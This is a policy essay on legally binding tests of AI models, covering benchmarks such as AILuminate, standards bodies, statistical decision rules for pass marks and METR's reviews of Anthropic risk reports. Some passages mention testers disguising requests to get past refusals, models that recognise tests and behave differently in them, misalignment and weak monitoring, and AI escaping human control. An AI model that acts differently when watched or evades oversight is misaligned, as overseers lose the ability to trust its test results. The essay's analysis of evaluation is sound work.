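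Most AILuminate grades depend on a comparison with a reference system built from openly available models. If the reference gives harmful answers to 3 per cent of the prompts and a new chatbot to 1 per cent, the chatbot's rate is a third of the reference's. Harder prompts will usually raise both rates, so the comparison may change less than the raw score, which is an advantage over a fixed percentage such as China's 90 per cent pass mark. But the grade also depends on the choice of reference. If MLCommons replaced the reference with one that failed on only 0.5 per cent of prompts, the same chatbot's rate would be twice the reference's.

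The grade counts harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would score very well. The Chinese standard addresses this by also testing for excessive refusals. Hidden prompts make it harder for developers to train for the test, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) say more generally that private methods and data hinder scrutiny. Their post appeared on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

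MLCommons has published grades for models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. The grades let customers compare products, but a published grade does not show that a developer used the test when deciding whether to release a model.

Supporters of a benchmark like AILuminate would have to take it through ISO and IEC's drafting, comment and voting stages to make it an international standard. The obvious place for it is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on AI testing whose planned parts include red-teaming and the quality of text-generating systems. A committee could standardise the procedure while another body kept the prompts secret, as NIST does with its face recognition photographs. Someone would also have to maintain the prompts and the reference system, because a published standard may go years without revision.

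Companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, for certification. Auditors check, for example, who is responsible for risks and whether staff follow the company's procedures. The certificate contains no score, and two certified companies could sell chatbots with very different rates of harmful answers. Certification can still establish things that the AILuminate benchmark cannot, such as whether anyone at the company has the authority to delay a release after a bad result.

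### Borrowing the authority of standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies gain unearned authority by describing their own evaluations in the language of standards. People trust a technical standard partly because subject experts wrote it and affected groups could take part. In other industries, committees agree on a standard before evaluators check products against it. AI companies and researchers often publish an evaluation before there is an agreed standard, and the evaluation then takes its place.

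OpenAI's website presents the company's work on child safety, bias and elections as evidence of its leadership in safety. What counts as election misinformation is partly a political question. A company that writes a test for it can appear to be an expert on elections, when its expertise is in AI. Companies can also choose whichever evaluations suit them, because there is little agreement on which are appropriate.

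Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that methods for testing AI were much less developed than those for cars and aircraft, and called for funding for research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and putting industry expertise at its centre. But the concern about immature tests is legitimate. In 1972 American judges blocked a car safety rule because its crash test dummy was too poorly specified, and the resulting delay also did harm.

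Their evidence is mainly what companies and officials have written and said. It shows that the language of standards is common, but not how far that language has persuaded legislators. Anthropic is fairly direct about the limits of its evaluations. It explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on tests that someone built.

Government involvement can also make a test seem more official than it is. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is intended to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Such a partnership is not the same as approval by a standards committee. NIST also accepts public submissions to its online catalogue of AI metrics and methods. It warns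 that a listing is not an endorsement, but a vendor's customers may not read the warning.

There is a good case for letting industry lead the technical work, because developers have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, and can revise a test within weeks. NIST based its draft partly on its experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. Industry has also produced good instruments before. General Motors, for example, developed the Hybrid III crash test dummy, which the US government later adopted. But the government published the drawings, took comments and set the injury limits itself. Governments could adopt a developer's benchmark in the same way if outsiders could check its validity and someone other than the developer decided what score was acceptable.

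Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough, because it could give evaluations more authority while still hiding the political choices in them. They want people to agree on a standard before the evaluation, and they want experts in the relevant harms and the people affected to help define what the evaluation measures. This would make tests more legitimate but slower to produce, and the models might change before the tests were ready.

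### Finding out whether a standard is any use

Publishing a standard does not mean that anyone uses it. In the report for NIST, Lane suggests several signs of adoption: purchases and downloads, citations, surveys of potential users, and checks on whether companies' published documents are consistent with the standard. Other signs are citations in regulations, the number of laboratories accredited for a test, and the number of certified products. Each of these signs can mislead. For example, someone may download a standard and never follow it, or a company may copy its vocabulary without changing its tests.

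It is harder to tell whether adoption does any good. Lane proposes setting out in advance how expert time and meetings should lead to a published document, then to adoption, and finally to goals such as more innovation or trustworthy systems. Researchers would collect data at each stage, preferably starting before the standard appears, and estimate what would have happened without it.

Suppose some makers of hiring software adopt a testing standard, and complaints about their products fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 applicants. Over the same period, complaints about other makers' products fall from 12 to 10. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives the standard's estimated effect, a reduction of two complaints per 1,000 applicants. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that without the standard, complaints would have fallen by the same amount in both groups. That may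 be false, because companies that volunteer for a standard may already be improving faster than the rest.

Such comparisons are particularly difficult in AI. Products change quickly, companies follow several standards at once, and if every large developer adopts the same standard, none is left for comparison. The final benefits may also take a long time to appear. Lane cites research on agriculture in which investments most commonly took 11 to 20 years to pay off, though AI may produce results sooner.

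Lane's approach is well tested in fields such as development economics, but nobody had applied it to standards. The report also undermines its case for evaluation by asserting that standards developed by consensus with their future users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, when an evaluation should test whether they do.

For guidance such as AI 800-2, researchers could start with a narrower outcome by asking several laboratories to test the same model before and after adopting the guidance, and checking whether their scores became closer. The American HbA1c programme relied on this kind of comparison, using identical blood samples, to show that its calibration was working.

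## What a rule based on a frontier model test must specify

Even if several laboratories agreed on a model's score, a legislature would still have to settle many details before attaching a legal duty to it. The following clause, invented for illustration, applies to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available.

> *Illustration: Before releasing a frontier model, its developer must show that the model gives a dangerous answer in at most 5 per cent of cases on the designated test.*

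Two honest laboratories could apply this clause to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because it does not define a dangerous answer or a case, or specify how a developer can "show" a rate from a limited number of questions.

### Defining the answer, the model and the effort

A clause on chemical weapons could count every answer that names a toxic substance, or only answers that would help a beginner past a step they couldn't work out from a textbook. The same model's rate might be 15 per cent under the broad definition and 1 per cent under the narrow one. JCGM's guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a requirement, reprinted by the International Organization of Legal Metrology as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), covers only properties defined in enough detail to have essentially one true value. To get close to that, the legislature would have to publish criteria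 for which answers count, with examples of some that do and some that don't.

Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a vague threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report (*Risk Report*, 2026).

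The rule must also define "case". If a model has a 4 per cent chance of giving a dangerous answer each time, someone who makes the same request ten times has about a 34 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.96^10). The model meets the limit if each answer counts as a case, but far exceeds it if a case is a user who tries ten times.

The mix of questions also matters. If a tenth of them concern the most dangerous step, and the model fails on 40 per cent of those and none of the others, its overall failure rate is only 4 per cent. A separate limit for the most serious subjects would catch this, if the test has enough questions on each. The clause also needs a limit on refusals, as in China's standard.

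"The model" could mean only the files that contain its parameters, or the whole service, including its standing instructions, the filters that screen requests and tools such as web search. A weaker filter might double the rate of dangerous answers without any change to the files. Updates can also change what was tested. Virginia's State Police named a tested face recognition algorithm, but routine maintenance kept updating it. The clause should therefore require the developer to record the configuration tested and list the changes that require a new test.

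In a test like this, elicitation includes trying to get round the model's refusals. A tester who makes each request once, in plain words, will probably get fewer dangerous answers than a team that spends a week disguising the requests. A wording that gets past one model's refusals may fail on another, so making everyone use the same wording does not solve the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but allows the prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do. The clause could instead fix the effort per model, for example at 100 hours of specialist work and a set amount of computing. Testers would still differ in skill, so laboratories would need to compare their results on the same model.

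### Hidden questions and fallible graders

Developers should not see the test questions in advance, but they need a public description of how testers write them and a set of practice questions. They also need a way to challenge mistakes. The testing body could show a developer a random sample of its model's failures and then retire those questions. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the clause should forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them.

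A hidden test needs a steady supply of new questions. As an incentive, NIST's programme for testing models on unpublished data lets experts who contribute a dataset see how leading models compare on it, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A person or a program then has to grade the answers. Suppose 6 per cent of a model's answers are dangerous, but the grader catches only 59 per cent of those, like the single AI judge that Cui and colleagues tested on Chinese content rules. If the grader raises no false alarms, the laboratory will report a rate of about 3.5 per cent and the model will probably pass. Asking more questions would make this figure more precise but would not correct it. JCGM's guide assumes that testers have already corrected for known systematic errors, which they can do here only if they know the grader's error rates.

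To find those rates, people have to grade a sample of the same answers. The International Network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring properties that software can score easily. Software can easily check whether an answer names a chemical, but it is much harder to judge whether the answer would help a beginner make a weapon. The clause should set a minimum accuracy for the grader and specify who settles disputed answers.

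### How many questions are enough

Suppose a laboratory puts 400 unrelated questions to the model and gets 16 dangerous answers, a rate of 4 per cent. That is below the limit, but a different 400 questions might have produced 12 dangerous answers or 22. To allow for this, the laboratory can calculate a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, by a method that gives a figure at or above the true rate in about 95 per cent of tests. For an observed rate p on n independent questions, a common approximation is:

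upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the measured rate is 4 per cent on 400 questions, the upper bound is 0.04 + 1.645 × 0.0098, or about 5.6 per cent. The developer has not shown that the rate is at most 5 per cent, so the model fails. If the measured rate is the same on 2,000 independent questions, the bound is about 4.7 per cent and the model passes.

But test writers often produce questions in families, for example by rewording one request ten times. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one version is more likely to do so for the others, so each rewording adds less information than a new request would. Suppose the 2,000 questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same group. The effective number of independent questions is:

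2,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) = 2,000 / 2.8 ≈ 714

The bound is now about 5.2 per cent, and the model fails again. A laboratory that ignored the grouping would calculate 4.7 per cent and pass the model. The clause must therefore require the laboratory to account for similarities between questions as well as to use a certain number of them.

A much safer model needs a far smaller test. If it gives no dangerous answers, 59 independent questions are enough, because a model with a true rate of 5 per cent would answer all of them safely less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). A model nearer the limit can easily fail by chance. One with a true rate of 4 per cent would fail a test of 2,000 independent questions about a quarter of the time. To reduce that to one time in 20, the laboratory would need about 4,400 questions.

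### Who bears the risk of a wrong decision

The clause places most of the risk of error on the developer by requiring it to "show" that the rate is within the limit. OIML calls this guarded acceptance, in which the measured value must be inside the limit by a margin called a guard band. The guard band reduces the consumer's risk (the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit) but raises the producer's risk (the chance of rejecting an item that meets it).

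Under simple acceptance, also called shared risk, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. When that value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50 per cent.

Guarded rejection requires clear evidence of a violation before anyone is penalised. In the guide's example, police enforce a 100 km/h speed limit with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

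The table applies the three rules to the illustrative clause, using 400 independent questions and 95 per cent one-sided bounds.

| Decision rule | Who bears most of the risk | 3% observed | 4% observed | 6% observed | 8% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | Developer | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Simple acceptance | Shared | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Guarded rejection | Public | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

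The choice between them is a policy decision and depends on how bad each mistake would be. Guarded rejection suits fines, because punishing an innocent company is unfair. Guarded acceptance is easier to defend for the release of a model that might help someone make a weapon. A developer that narrowly fails can pay for a larger test, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

A numerical limit alone does not settle any of this. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, explains why simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule. Simple acceptance can work if the law also caps the uncertainty. Under a rule described in OIML's guide, a measuring instrument's error must be within the permitted maximum, and the expanded uncertainty (twice the standard uncertainty) must be no more than a third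 of that maximum. If the AI clause capped expanded uncertainty at one percentage point, a laboratory that observed a 4 per cent rate would need about 1,540 independent questions.

### What NIST found with 22 models

All these calculations assume that the law covers requests beyond those in the test. If the measurand were the failure rate on one fixed list of 400 questions, and the model always answered each question the same way, 16 failures would make the rate exactly 4 per cent, and the model would pass under all three rules.

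In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction. They call performance on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on all similar questions generalized accuracy. To see how much the choice matters, they analysed the results of 22 leading models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

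On GPQA-Diamond, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark could have contained other questions. Two models could therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider field. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, adds that the usual calculation, which treats the score as a simple average, gives valid margins for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

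Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. It gave similar scores with narrower margins of error. A developer near the legal limit might therefore pass under this method and fail under a simple average of the same answers. The mixed model also depends on more assumptions about the data. The law should name the method in advance so that nobody can choose it after seeing the results.

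The NIST work also helps in deciding whether to add more questions or more runs of each question. The models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. Results on each penguin question were more consistent from run to run, but they varied more between questions. Extra questions would therefore help more on the penguin task, and extra runs would help more on the fallacy task. For the illustrative clause, a laboratory that ran 400 questions five times each could not count them as 2,000 independent questions.

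### Who may run the test

A developer can defeat a good decision rule by choosing which results to submit. Under the 95 per cent bound, a model just over the limit has about a one-in-20 chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten slightly different versions of it, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The clause should therefore require laboratories to register every official attempt before it starts and report them all.

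An outside tester makes selective reporting harder but still depends on the developer for access. The terms can vary considerably, as they did in METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

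For a study published in November, METR had much more access. Anthropic could redact unpublished information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

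That concern is legitimate, especially if publication would help competitors build more capable models faster. But a tester whose result has legal force should not need the developer's permission to report a failure. The clause could let the tester send its full evidence to the regulator and publish the score, the method and a description of anything withheld. It should also require the tester to be accredited for the particular test and, like the proposed evaluation clearinghouse, stop developers from choosing their own testers.

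### Replacing a test that has aged

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. If a legislature had set 10 per cent as the threshold for an exceptional model when the index was introduced, several models would have been above it 13 months later, whereas Europe took 41 months to go from requesting AI standards to citing the first one in law.

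A test can also become too easy to be informative. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit from the results. It used earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. To set a limit by testing alone, METR would have needed more hard tasks.

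A legislature can make the test replaceable without changing the law by defining the harm, the 5 per cent limit and the decision rule in the law and putting the test procedure in a separate document. But a new test can change the law's strictness by accident. If the same models give dangerous answers to 4 per cent of the old questions and 8 per cent of the new ones, they will pass the old test and fail the new one. Unless the legislature wants a stricter test, laboratories can prevent this by running both tests on the same frozen models and adjusting the new test's mix of questions until the results agree. They can't rely on people to judge whether the questions are equally hard. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned and how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

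Expiry dates force officials to review a test. Virginia's face recognition act expired as a whole, but a law could instead make each version of a test expire after, say, 18 months. It would then have to specify what happens if no replacement is ready. Developers gain from delay if the duty lapses, while a slow agency can block every new model if releases have to stop. Briefly extending the old test is a less harmful default, although its results may mean little by then.

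Delegated updates are the fastest of the three, because an agency can replace leaked questions or a faulty grader without new legislation. However, an agency might loosen a limit while claiming to adjust a technical detail, as Paris, Brussels and Madrid accused the European Commission of doing with diesel emissions. The law can reduce this risk by letting the agency change the questions, the grader and the elicitation budget, but not the harm being tested for or the 5 per cent limit.

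The three methods work best together. The law sets the limit, the agency chooses the test, and an expiry date makes the agency act. None of them helps if nobody has built a better test, so the law must also fund its development.

### Capability and safety

A model that gives dangerous answers 4 per cent of the time may be poor at chemistry, or it may be good at chemistry and usually refuse to answer. The more capable model is more dangerous if someone steals it, removes its refusal training or finds a prompt that gets past its filters. A law should therefore require a separate test of the model's ability, with the safeguards switched off.

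A model that completes a dangerous task in a properly controlled test has the ability to do it, but a model may fail because the tester used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. A high score can therefore justify a legal duty at once, while a low score should justify an exemption only if the tester can show a serious effort to raise the score.

A good result on a safety test is harder to interpret than a bad one. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, but 2,000 harmless answers show only how it behaves on questions like those in the test. Users may write in other languages, hold much longer conversations or connect the model to tools that the laboratory never tried. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August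 report.

Jurkovic and colleagues had to judge both capability and safety when they reviewed the August report in October. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

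This was an expert judgement about one company, based on that company's own account, and another group might have weighed the evidence differently. But it matters for any law that treats a low risk estimate as evidence of good behaviour. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, its successor may not be safe. Anthropic warns in its report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A developer should therefore have to state how far its safety case depends on limited ability, and repeat the ability tests for each new model.

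### Whether to wait for firmer science

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that companies' claims are ready for auditors to verify. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught their models to do well on those benchmarks.

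This is a strong argument against setting a pass mark now for that kind of risk. A poor test would give unsafe models official approval. Developers would train their models to pass it, and companies that had built their procedures around it would resist replacing it. Dangerous answers to chemistry questions are easier to measure than a tendency to escape control, but the definitions, graders and elicitation methods for measuring them are still unsettled too.

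Waiting also has risks, because developers keep releasing stronger models in the meantime. The science may also progress slowly if each company keeps testing in its own way. A legislature can require reports first and add pass marks later. Each developer would have an approved laboratory run the same test and would publish the rate of dangerous answers, its upper bound, the model's configuration, the elicitation budget and the number of attempts. No model would fail at this stage, but regulators would learn how much results vary between laboratories and whether models with lower rates cause fewer problems in use. HbA1c testing developed in roughly this order, with comparable results first and a threshold for diagnosis years later.

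Cotra also wants standards eventually, enforced across the industry and internationally, but would begin with broader investigations than a common test allows. Evaluators would form hypotheses about risk, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they could. Other companies could then copy what worked, outside scientists could join the debate, and readers could tell which evaluators were competent. A compulsory test could get in the way of this work if it took up most of the evaluators' time. A fairly short common test would leave time for the investigations, which might reveal dangers that the test should cover.

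The reporting stage could also become permanent. New York City still requires employers to publish bias ratios without setting a limit on them. To avoid this, the law could set a date by which the agency must adopt a pass mark or explain publicly why it has not.

Until then, a developer could report a rate of 40 per cent and release the model anyway. For the most serious harms, the legislature could add a loose provisional limit, such as 20 per cent, and use guarded rejection, so that only a clear violation would block a release. On 400 independent questions, an observed rate of 40 per cent would have a lower bound of about 36 per cent, which is too far over the limit for sampling error to explain.
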